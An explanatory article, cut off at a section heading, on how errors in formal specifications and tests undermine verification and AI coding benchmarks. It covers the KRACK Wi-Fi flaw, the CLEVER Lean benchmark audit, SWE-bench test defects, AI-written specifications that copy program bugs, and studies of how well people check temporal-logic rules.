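When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. The laptop installs the key after the third message and confirms with the fourth. It then numbers each packet it sends and combines the key with that number to produce a keystream, a string of bits that scrambles the packet. The encryption is safe only if the laptop never uses the same number twice with the same key.

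The attack makes the laptop do that:

1. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
2. The access point concludes that its third message was lost and sends it again.
3. The laptop installs the same key a second time and restarts its packet numbers.
4. New packets get the same keystreams as earlier ones.

A four-bit example shows why this is serious. Scrambling flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1. With the keystream 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100 and the message 0011 becomes 0101. Attackers can often guess the content of routine network traffic. One who sees both results and guesses the first message can compare 1010 with 1100 to get the keystream, 0110. Applying it to 0101 reveals the second message, 0011.

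The Stanford proof showed that the key stays secret and that the laptop and the access point can be sure of each other's identity. Both remained true during the attack, since the attacker reads packets without learning the key. The proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key. Cryptographers had separately shown that the encryption method is secure, with the precondition that packet numbers never repeat under one key. The Stanford proof had no postcondition that guaranteed this.

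KRACK was therefore a specification fault in the narrow sense, and a much more harmful one than the two that Fonseca and colleagues found. The mistake was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so careful programmers who followed it produced vulnerable devices. Some versions of Linux and Android were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after first installing it, as the standard suggested, and so installed a key of all zeros the second time. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring a repeated third message, which protected them from this form of the attack.

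## Errors in human-written specifications and tests

In the KRACK case, people wrote both the faulty standard and the code that followed it. In benchmarks, the sets of tasks researchers use to measure AI systems, people wrote most of the specifications, but an AI does the implementing. AI systems now solve so many of these tasks that mistakes in the tasks themselves cause a large part of the remaining failures.

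### The CLEVER benchmark and its audit

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming problems with hand-written formal specifications in Lean, adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 short Python exercises. Annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's. Some earlier benchmarks had automatically generated specifications that accepted a program that always returned zero, and CLEVER was supposed to have no such loopholes. The best AI systems tested solved 1 of the 161 problems.

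Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the problems to agents running three newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each problem has four tasks:

1. Write a formal specification from the English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to the human-written specification, called the reference.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference.

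An agent that couldn't finish a task could report failure or argue that a mistake in the problem made the task impossible. In the second task, it could also report that the two specifications followed different but defensible readings of the English.

The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references. In 13 more problems, the description had a second valid reading that didn't match the reference. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's arguments, which typically included a concrete counterexample, and sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which had no part in compiling the list of errors, between them faulted 77 of its 81 entries (the 80 references and one problem with a faulty helper function).

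CLEVER has been public since February 2025, so the models may have seen it during training. But a model that had memorised the references would tend to reproduce their errors rather than report them. Sosso and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 problems. It faulted 7 of the 9 flawed references and none of the others.

| Problems the agent solved | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
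|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, by CLEVER's own rules (of 161) | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against a sound reference (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | 151 | 142 | 118 |
| Program proved against a flawed reference (of 81) | 34 | 33 | 24 |

By CLEVER's own rules, even Claude seems to fail on most of the problems. With sound references, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 92.3 percent, and Claude reached 96.2 percent with its own valid specifications. The jump from 1 solved problem to 59 is partly due to longer time limits, which rose from ten minutes per problem in the original evaluation to between one and four hours per attempt in the new one.

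For short exercises like these, the results strongly support the prediction that errors will concentrate in specifications. Half of the references were wrong, while the best agent failed on only 6 of the 78 problems whose references were sound. Those failures were also visible because the agent produced no proof.

The last row of the table is more worrying because Claude proved 34 programs correct against references that were wrong, and Lean accepted the proofs. Claude completed proofs for 13 of the 17 problems in which Sosso and colleagues identified a type of mistake that made the reference too weak, but for only 21 of the other 64. A program proved against a weak specification may still be correct, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The proof attempts exposed about half of the flawed references, and comparing specifications exposed most of the rest.

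### What the mistakes looked like

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contained a mistake in expressing an idea in Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was confusing "if" with "and". For example, Problem 49 requires computing a remainder after division by *p*, which makes sense only if *p* is positive. The specification should read "if *p* is positive, the result is the remainder", but it reads "*p* is positive, and the result is the remainder". No result can make that true when *p* is 0, and the theorem covers every input, so no program can satisfy it, even one that is correct for every positive *p*.

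Another 12 problems had missing parentheses. Problem 45 asks for the area of a triangle with side *a* and height *h*. A simplified version of the mistake looks like this:

```
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → result = a * h / 2)
```

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The author wanted two rules, one for a side of zero and one for every other side. But Lean groups everything after the first arrow together, so both rules apply only when *a* is 0. For a triangle with side 3 and height 4, the specification accepts the correct area, 6, but also 100 and −1.

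Problem 72 asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most *w*. In words, the reference has four rules:

- If the answer is true, the list reads the same both ways.
- If the answer is true, the sum is at most *w*.
- If the list doesn't read the same both ways, the answer is false.
- If the sum is more than *w*, the answer is false.

The last two rules only restate the first two, and none of them ever requires the answer "true", so a program that always answers "false" satisfies the specification. Thakur and colleagues published this specification as an example of good practice. It replaced a correct version that said "if and only if", because a model could copy that version straight into its program.

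In 21 problems, the reference misstated the task. The reference for problem 89 shifts letters in the wrong direction, so it describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it. The one for problem 94 selects the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest. A program proved to meet either reference would do the wrong thing.

Many of the other mistakes affect only unusual inputs, such as an empty string or a negative length, and a programmer who read the specification would probably know what its author meant. A proof checker checks only what is written, so small slips matter more in a formal specification than in an English one, but they are also easier to find automatically. Sosso and colleagues recommend checking for the 48 Lean slips while people are still writing the specification.

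### When two readings are both defensible

CLEVER accepts an agent's specification only if the agent proves it equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both. If the reference is wrong, this rule rejects every correct specification. Even with a correct reference, it can reject a correct specification because the agent fails to prove the equivalence.

Problem 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. For the input [3, −1, 2], the reference specification accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3] because it doesn't constrain order. Claude's specification requires the original order, so it accepts only [3, 2]. The problem description allows either reading, but Claude got no credit because the two specifications aren't equivalent.

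In Sosso and colleagues' first run, 147 of Claude's specifications were valid readings of the description, but only 59 matched the reference. They tried to close this gap by giving Claude worked examples and advice on matters such as unusual inputs. The number of valid specifications rose to 157, but matches fell to 56. Finally, they asked for every admissible reading of the 105 problems that still had no match. Claude wrote 290 candidates, of which 15 matched, covering 11 problems. About half of the differences they classified in these runs concerned which inputs the specification should cover and what should happen at their limits.

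The task in Problem 32 is to find a number at which a given polynomial equals zero. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact answer, but the reference accepted a close approximation, an allowance missing from the description. The answer must also be a fraction, and the solution of x³ + 2 = 0 isn't one, so no program can satisfy a specification that follows the English description literally.

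The equivalence rule can also accept useless specifications. Suppose one specification describes sorting a list and another describes reversing it, and both make an impossible demand for the empty list. No program satisfies either, so the same programs (none) satisfy both, and Lean accepts a proof that they are equivalent. Claude produced vacuous proofs like this for problems 67 and 160. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would rule them out.

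### Testing a specification before anyone writes the code

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, look for faulty specifications with property-based testing. They apply the method to the specification instead of to a program, starting from test cases with known answers. For each test case, their tool checks three things:

1. The input satisfies the precondition.
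2. The right output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition.

The tool can't try every output other than the correct one, so for the third check it generates random outputs and then makes small changes to the correct one. It turns "true" into "false", adds a little to a number, or changes, deletes or inserts an element of a list. In the sorting example, deleting one 3 from [1, 3, 3] gives [1, 3], which is wrong but would be accepted by a specification that requires only an ordered list with the same members.

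Feng and colleagues give the example of a function that decides whether a list would be in order if rotated, as [3, 4, 1, 2] would. A draft postcondition required the list to have this property if the answer is "true". For the list [1, 2, 3], the right answer is "true", and the first two checks pass. The third check uses the wrong answer, "false", and the draft accepts that too. The fix is to require that the answer be "true" if and only if the list has the property. The draft's precondition also wrongly excluded lists with fewer than two elements, but this test couldn't reveal that because its list has three.

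With no help from a language model, the method found 13 faults in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, and 18 in CLEVER within a day on one laptop. Finding the 13 VERINA faults took nine minutes of testing, whereas checking the same benchmark with an AI prover took about eight hours. The prover helped raise the VERINA total to 16, or 8.5 percent of the benchmark's specifications. Ye and colleagues report that at least two of VERINA's authors had reviewed every problem by hand, and that they had also checked each specification against wrong outputs.

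Of the 18 CLEVER faults, 16 were postconditions that accepted wrong outputs. Going by the problem numbers, 14 of the 18 are among the audit's 80 flawed references, so the tests missed the other 66. This is probably partly because the tool used CLEVER's own test cases, which can't reveal a mistake about empty lists unless one of them includes an empty list. The tool also missed problem 72, although changing "true" to "false" should have exposed it. Thakur and colleagues deliberately wrote specifications that Lean can't simply evaluate, which may have made this one hard to test.

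The four that don't overlap include problems 29 and 30, which are similar. The third check assumes that each input has only one right output, so Feng and colleagues counted both references as too weak because they ignore order. The audit counted them as defensible readings. A tool can show that a specification accepts both [3, 2] and [2, 3], but someone still has to decide whether it should accept both.

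### Tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

Most coding benchmarks use tests as the specification. SWE-bench gives an AI agent the code of a real project and a description of a reported problem. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests, including those that came with the programmers' own fix. If these tests require a detail that the description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message, they will reject a correct fix that lacks it.

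OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three annotators rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 of these that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). In at least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. The share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models had trouble with. Still, these tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16 percent of a set that people had already screened for this fault.

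The tests also accept wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea behind mutation testing of chips by generating plausible but wrong fixes and adding tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted, or about 20 percent, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. But in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests depended on details of the project's own fix and so could reject correct solutions. Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove those tests before the main evaluation.

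Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports repairing 391 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and discarding 89, a total of 66 percent. This figure is higher partly because it includes lesser defects, such as instructions that give away part of the solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a separate revision of SWE-Bench Pro changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

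In the largest of these audits, reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write a different fix and run the tests to confirm that they rejected it. A model did so for 1,091 tasks (48 percent), and both model families confirmed 963 of them. The test runs prove that the fixes were rejected, but the claim that those fixes are correct rests on the models' judgment.

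Many of the missing details are names. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that 25 of 98 tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark had a test relying on a name or file path that an agent could neither find in the description nor work out. Parts of the work with such a test failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. In four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or an AI summary. It was almost absent where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

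These rates probably overstate how often tests mislead people in ordinary software work, because the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and they are used to judge someone else's only in the benchmark. But a company that tells an agent to keep working until the existing tests pass is using its tests in the same way.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that adding tests will never solve the problem. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time. They want benchmarks to require proofs against formal specifications instead. A proof does cover the inputs that tests leave out, but CLEVER required such proofs for the HumanEval problems, and half of its specifications turned out to be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues mention an overflow bug in Java's binary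 search, caused by adding two large numbers, that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A proof would have caught it only if the specification treated Java's integers as limited in size.

### AI found the human errors

The people who wrote and reviewed CLEVER missed 80 faulty references that AI agents later found. In an earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues, AI provers were asked only to prove theorems from CLEVER and VERINA, without seeing the English descriptions. They also identified 23 faulty entries, and Claude sometimes proposed a correction and proved the corrected theorem without being asked.

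Claude seems to have written better specifications than the annotators. Over three runs, it produced at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems. This suggests that human authorship may be the weak point, and that having an AI write the specification as well as the implementation could remove many of the errors.

The comparison favors Claude, however. Its figure counts the best of up to six attempts at each problem, and a single run gave 91 or 98 percent. The judge was usually another instance of Claude, which compared each specification with the reference and counted it as valid if it found no fault. Sosso and colleagues inspected the results, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the findings about its own benchmark. Later proof attempts also exposed a few faults in Claude's specifications that the comparison with the reference had missed.

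The audit also had an advantage that many software projects lack, because each problem states its purpose in both English and Lean, and an agent can look for places where the two disagree. If the English had asked for the smallest prime when its author wanted the largest, the agents would have had no way to know. CLEVER's reviewers had overlooked the errors in the Lean text, but CLEVER's authors could recognise every one once they had a short explanation and a counterexample.

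## How well AI writes specifications

In the CLEVER audit, Claude turned short English descriptions into valid formal specifications for almost every problem. If AI could do the same for ordinary software, mistakes in formal notation would no longer be the weak point, and people would only have to supply a good description. However, several other studies from 2026 report much lower success rates, including one that used a newer model than any in the audit.

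### Specifications that copy the bug

Anyone who wants to verify existing software needs a specification for code that may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave a language model a task description and one program, without saying whether the program was correct. The model wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for C, and the tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied it. To get concise answers, the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

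If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. In an invented example, a shop charges 5 euros for delivery but nothing for orders of 50 euros or more, and the program wrongly charges for an order of exactly 50. The study's four main classes of specification would look like this:

| Class | Specification of the delivery charge | Does the faulty program pass? |
|---|---|---|
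| Correct | 0 for orders of 50 or more, otherwise 5 | No |
| Wrong | 0 for orders of 50 or less, otherwise 5 | No |
| Weak | Either 0 or 5 | Yes |
| Misled | 0 for orders above 50, otherwise 5 | Yes |

The weak specification leaves the charge open. The misled one is exact, but it repeats the program's mistake, so the proof certifies the bug.

For each of the three models, only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs got a specification that counted as correct:

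| Result for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| No clear class | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Frama-C passed few programs, whether correct or wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, it passed 73 of the 500 correct programs (15 percent) and 83 of the 903 wrong ones (9 percent), so a pass was weak evidence that a program was correct. GPT-5.5 did better, with 25 percent of the correct programs and 4 percent of the wrong ones passing.

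Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer weak specifications than GPT-5.4-mini, but it still wrote 27 misled ones, compared with 48 for GPT-5.4-mini. A likely reason is that a capable model includes more precise detail, and the code is the easiest place to get it.

One of the correct programs, which counts the cells in a diamond shape with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, shows how this happens. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 repeated the formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given also the description, which builds each diamond from the next smaller one, GPT-5.5 defined the count that way, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula follows. The second specification is more useful because it could have exposed a wrong formula, which the first would have repeated. But anyone who judged the two by whether the proof succeeded would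 have preferred the first.

Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running up to 40 test cases against each, but their rule doesn't cleanly separate misled specifications from weak ones. A specification that reproduced a bug exactly would accept every run in which the program gave a wrong answer, so the rule would classify it as weak. However, people who examined 150 of the specifications by hand also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

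The researchers then had the models work out the precondition and postcondition from the description before using the code. Across the three models, the number of correct specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of feedback from Frama-C and an AI judge raised it to 799, or 29 percent, but GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251. When a proof fails, either the specification or the program may be wrong. If the program is wrong but the model treats the specification as the error, it will revise the specification to fit the bug.

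GPT-5.5 could often tell that a program was wrong, though it struggled to write a specification that exposed the error. In a separate test on 557 of the programs, it described in English what each step does and then judged whether the program met the requirement. It accepted 87.5 percent of the correct programs and only 6.4 percent of the wrong ones. These judgments are not proofs, but for now they are a better guide than the model's specifications to whether such a program is correct.

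### Verified programs without a postcondition

A program can also pass because its specification requires almost nothing. Model checkers for chips detect many such vacuous passes automatically, but evaluations of AI-written code often report only how many programs the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what the verifier had proved in such a case. They reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems.

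The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to the separate specification. The results were similar on two other problem sets, where the verifier accepted 97.2 and 92.2 percent of the programs, and 2.7 and 2.3 percent of those accepted had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

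Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, it looks roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

`MaxCorrect` is a good specification, since it requires the result to be in the list and no smaller than any other element. But the method has no `ensures` line, so Dafny never checks the method against it. Dafny still checks other things, such as whether the method always finishes, which it does.

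Adding the missing line helps only if the specification itself is strong enough. In the second version it isn't:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 and satisfies its postcondition. A check for the missing link takes less than ten milliseconds per component and would catch the first version but accept the second.

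Vempaty and colleagues stress that the 1.9 percent figure needs careful interpretation. A missing link doesn't prove that a specification is empty, since a postcondition such as `ensures r == 2*x` can state the whole requirement without referring to anything else. The prompt also never asked for a postcondition. Its worked example, which the researchers copied from the original pipeline, contained a set of tests and a method without a postcondition. Dafny assumes during the proof that these tests succeed and checks them only when the program runs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude can write a postcondition when asked. It is better evidence that the word "verified" can mislead, because a reader who saw only the 99.1 percent figure would assume that the proofs covered the programs' results. Most of the programs were right, but the evidence for that comes from HumanEval's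 tests, which 92.6 percent of all attempts passed.

The researchers' own pipeline is stricter. Separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof, and the pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. It then translates the result into Rust. On one set of basic programming problems, 1,080 programs fully met this standard, and 124 of them (11.5 percent) still failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 percent). Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but faults in the translation or the tests could have the same effect, and the study doesn't separate the three.

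The other 1,316 programs in the harder set had a proof and passed every hidden test. The researchers checked their specifications directly, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 of the specifications, or 40.7 percent, passed. Most of the remaining programs were apparently correct but had a faulty specification, much like the IronFleet server whose code filtered out repeated requests although its specification didn't require this.

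Smaller models have more trouble with weak conditions, although training helps. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked open models to insert checks into correct programs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.90 for checks that ran, 0.63 for checks that held when the program worked correctly, and 0.26 for checks that rejected faulty versions of the program. A typical useless check requires a list to have at least zero elements. They then trained the models on checks that had rejected faulty versions, which raised the score for rejecting such versions by up to 358 percent. This training requires a trusted program from which to make the faulty versions. Someone who doesn't know whether the program is right, as in the study of contest programs, can't be sure which version is faulty.

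### Separating bad specifications from weak provers

A low score may reflect the test more than the model's ability. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write Rocq specifications for HumanEval problems, giving each model the description and a correct program. To pass, a specification had to accept every known right answer for its problem, about 756 on average, and reject ten wrong ones. Rocq can't run most specifications, so an AI prover had to construct a proof for each right answer.

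The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 problems (28 percent). The weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote specifications that passed for 2. Specialists in formal verification also wrote and reviewed a specification for every problem, but the same prover could verify the correct answers against only 50 of them (30 percent). It is far more likely that the prover failed on many good specifications than that the specialists were wrong most of the time. Gemini's score was therefore close to the highest that could be expected on this test.

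The results from before the hard proofs are more informative about the models. Of Gemini's 164 specifications, 36 weren't valid Rocq, compared with 151 of DeepSeek's. Yang and colleagues conclude that invalid notation was the main failure, and that models seldom misunderstood what the program should do. No specification that accepted all the right answers also accepted a wrong one, though ten wrong answers per problem is a weak test. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The program the models saw was correct, so copying it could do no harm.

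### Translating programmers' tests into Lean

HumanEval problems are short and self-contained, while code in real projects depends on other code. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 property-based tests from 497 open-source Python projects and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to translate them into Lean. Each test already states a general rule, so the models only had to restate a specification that a programmer had written. They produced Lean code that compiled for 2,623 of the tests (35 percent), usually in several versions, for a total of 9,415 specifications.

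Some translations were trivial. When a model failed to infer what a sorting function returns, it sometimes gave the function a return type with only one member, then wrote a theorem that the function returns that member. Every function with that return type satisfies the theorem. Dougherty and colleagues filter out such cases automatically. In 41 percent of the remaining specifications, the function is only a stub, so the theorem constrains no real code.

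A subtler failure involves a Python program that stores public alerts. The program stores each alert under a key made from its sender, identifier and time, so a second alert with the same key replaces the first. The Lean version adds each alert to the end of a list, and its theorem states that adding a list of alerts gives back that list. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but it leaves out replacement. The model had not seen the code that stores the alerts or the test's condition that no two keys are equal, which was defined elsewhere. The translation still scored 0.75 for "structural faithfulness", above the median of 0.65. The score compares features such as parameters and assertions, and it gives full marks for dependencies when the software finds none, which happened in 40 percent of the specifications.

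The method also loses some requirements. It replaces databases, networks and clocks with placeholders that have no defined behaviour, so it can't express, for example, a test that a response arrives within 100 milliseconds.

An agent that can explore a project and run its code should avoid some of these mistakes. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers general properties of Python packages and tests whether they hold on random inputs. It found bugs in the widely used packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and the developers have fixed several. A failing test gives people a concrete case to examine, and the researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

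### Rules that nobody wrote down

A model that infers properties from code has to guess what the programmers intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines bugs that break a program's implicit rules. One such rule might be that an image decoder must produce the same picture whether it reads a file all at once or in pieces. A program can break this rule without crashing, in which case ordinary automated tools have nothing to detect.

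*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old bugs in widely used software, including nine in the database SQLite. When Claude reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 bugs if it had to infer the rules and 20 if researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. When it instead tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found 8 with inferred rules and all 21 with supplied rules.

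This is close to a direct test of whether the missing specification was the binding constraint, and for Mythos 5 it largely was. The measured effect is probably too large, though, because each rule the researchers supplied was the one the bug broke, so Claude learned where to look as well as what the code should do. A complete list of SQLite's rules would be much less of a hint.

Newer models also infer more of the rules themselves. When the code review was run without supplied rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input, out of up to 1,000 per run, that made the old and repaired programs behave differently. The researchers assumed that a model which produced such an input had understood the rule, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Pogorelec reports that in separate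 work the researchers also found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of Linux.

### Why the success rates differ

The success rates come from very different tasks:

| | Sosso and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | Description | Description and correct program | Description and wrong program |
| Working conditions | Agent with Lean and hours of time | Prompted model | Prompted model, thinking mode off |
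| Language | Lean | Rocq | ACSL |
| Who or what judged | Mostly another instance of Claude | AI-written proofs about test cases | Test runs |
| Best result in one run | 98% | 28% | 26% |

Tools explain only part of the difference between the Lean and ACSL results. An agent that can run Lean sees its syntax errors and fixes them. Without such feedback, 20 percent of GPT-5.5's first ACSL specifications for wrong programs were invalid. Feedback from Frama-C cut this to 6 percent, but the share of faithful specifications rose only from 26 to 28 percent.

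Reasoning time may matter more, though none of these studies measured its effect. GPT-5.5 judged programs well when it worked through them in English, which suggests it would also write better specifications with thinking mode on.

The choice of specification language affects how much of the code a model has to see. The Lean and Rocq specifications in these studies only relate inputs to outputs. Frama-C also needs a loop invariant to prove anything about a loop. The invariant is a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats, and a model has to find it in the code. When the models saw only the description and the first line of a correct function, Frama-C proved 5 of 663 programs with simple loops and none with nested loops. Using ACSL therefore means that the model sees any bugs in the program, while CLEVER's agents could write their specifications before any program existed.

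Differences in how the specifications were judged probably account for much of the remaining gap. Claude's 98 percent may be too high if the instance that judged the specifications made the same mistakes as the one that wrote them. The 26 percent for GPT-5.5 leaves out 303 specifications that were often too complicated for the automatic tests. If all of them were faithful, the true figure would be 60 percent. In a sample of 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications, people judged 15 to be correct where the tests had identified only 7 as correct, so the true figure is likely to be well above 26 percent.

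Some studies changed one condition at a time. Wang and colleagues varied what the models saw, but only for correct programs, and Yang and colleagues checked the same specifications with different provers. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which compares four GPT-5.6 agents on VERINA and CLEVER, can't fully isolate the effect of prompting or repair because the agents also had different budgets. A more informative experiment would give one agent the same problems twice, once with a faulty program and once without. Until someone runs it, it is safer to have an agent write the postcondition before it sees any code and use the code only for the loop invariants.

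Even the high success rates depend on a good description from someone who has already decided what the program should do. Wang and colleagues point out that contest problems are usually more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements, and HumanEval's descriptions typically include examples of the correct output.

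## How well people check specifications

CLEVER's internal reviews missed the mistakes in its benchmark, which the team recognised once it saw a counterexample. Someone who approves an AI-written specification usually has no counterexample. Several research groups have measured how well people do without one by showing them right and wrong specifications and counting the correct judgments.

### Would a robot that follows the rules always win?

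In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on rules for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. The robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while keeping away from red players, who don't move. The rules are in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the G ("always") and F ("eventually") of the arbiter example. An invented set of rules, for a robot that starts at home and has 30 steps, might look like this:

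```
G[0,30] (distance to red > 1)
∧ F[0,20] (at flag)
∧ F[0,30] (at home)
```

The robot must stay more than one square from red throughout, reach the flag by step 20 and be at home at some point in the 30 steps. These rules are easy to mistake for a description of winning, but they let the robot walk to the flag and stay there, because being at home at step 0 satisfies the last rule. The last two rules should be `F[0,20] (at flag ∧ F[0,10] (at home))`, which requires the robot to get home within 10 steps of being at the flag.

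Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Participants earned extra money for each right answer, but they were right only 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33 percent. Someone who answered that the rules guaranteed a win every time, without reading them, would have scored about 50 percent, because that was the right answer in half of the cases.

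Siu and colleagues showed the rules in three formats: the formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length of the rules made a significant difference to their accuracy. All the rules were short, though. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were equivalent to a paragraph of text at most.

Participants tended to approve the rules whether or not they guaranteed a win, so they were more often right than wrong when the rules did guarantee one and more often wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, it is easy to picture the robot fetching the flag and walking home, a plan that satisfies every rule.

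The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods scored only a little higher, and they were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

### Asking people to show their work

In a follow-up, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder before answering. They gave 55 adults a simpler game, in which the robot only has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. One group just answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw paths that the rules allow, either three winning paths to answer "valid" or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

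The group that answered without drawing paths got 62 percent right. The groups that drew paths got 66 percent without the software check and 67 percent with it, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall accuracy of 65 percent is not much better than 45 percent, because guessing gives 50 percent when there are only two answers, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up.

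Approval bias did not recur in this experiment, as people did about equally well on valid and invalid rules. The design may have contributed to this, because two of the three groups had to draw three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it.

The paths people drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. In the group without the software check, 34 percent of the paths broke the rules. Understanding the rules was not enough, either. When the rules were faulty, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected them. Drawing a legal winning path shows that the robot can win, but people had to judge whether the rules also allowed it to lose.

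One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them. They also wonder whether lawyers and forensic accountants would do better than logicians.

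### Common misreadings of temporal logic

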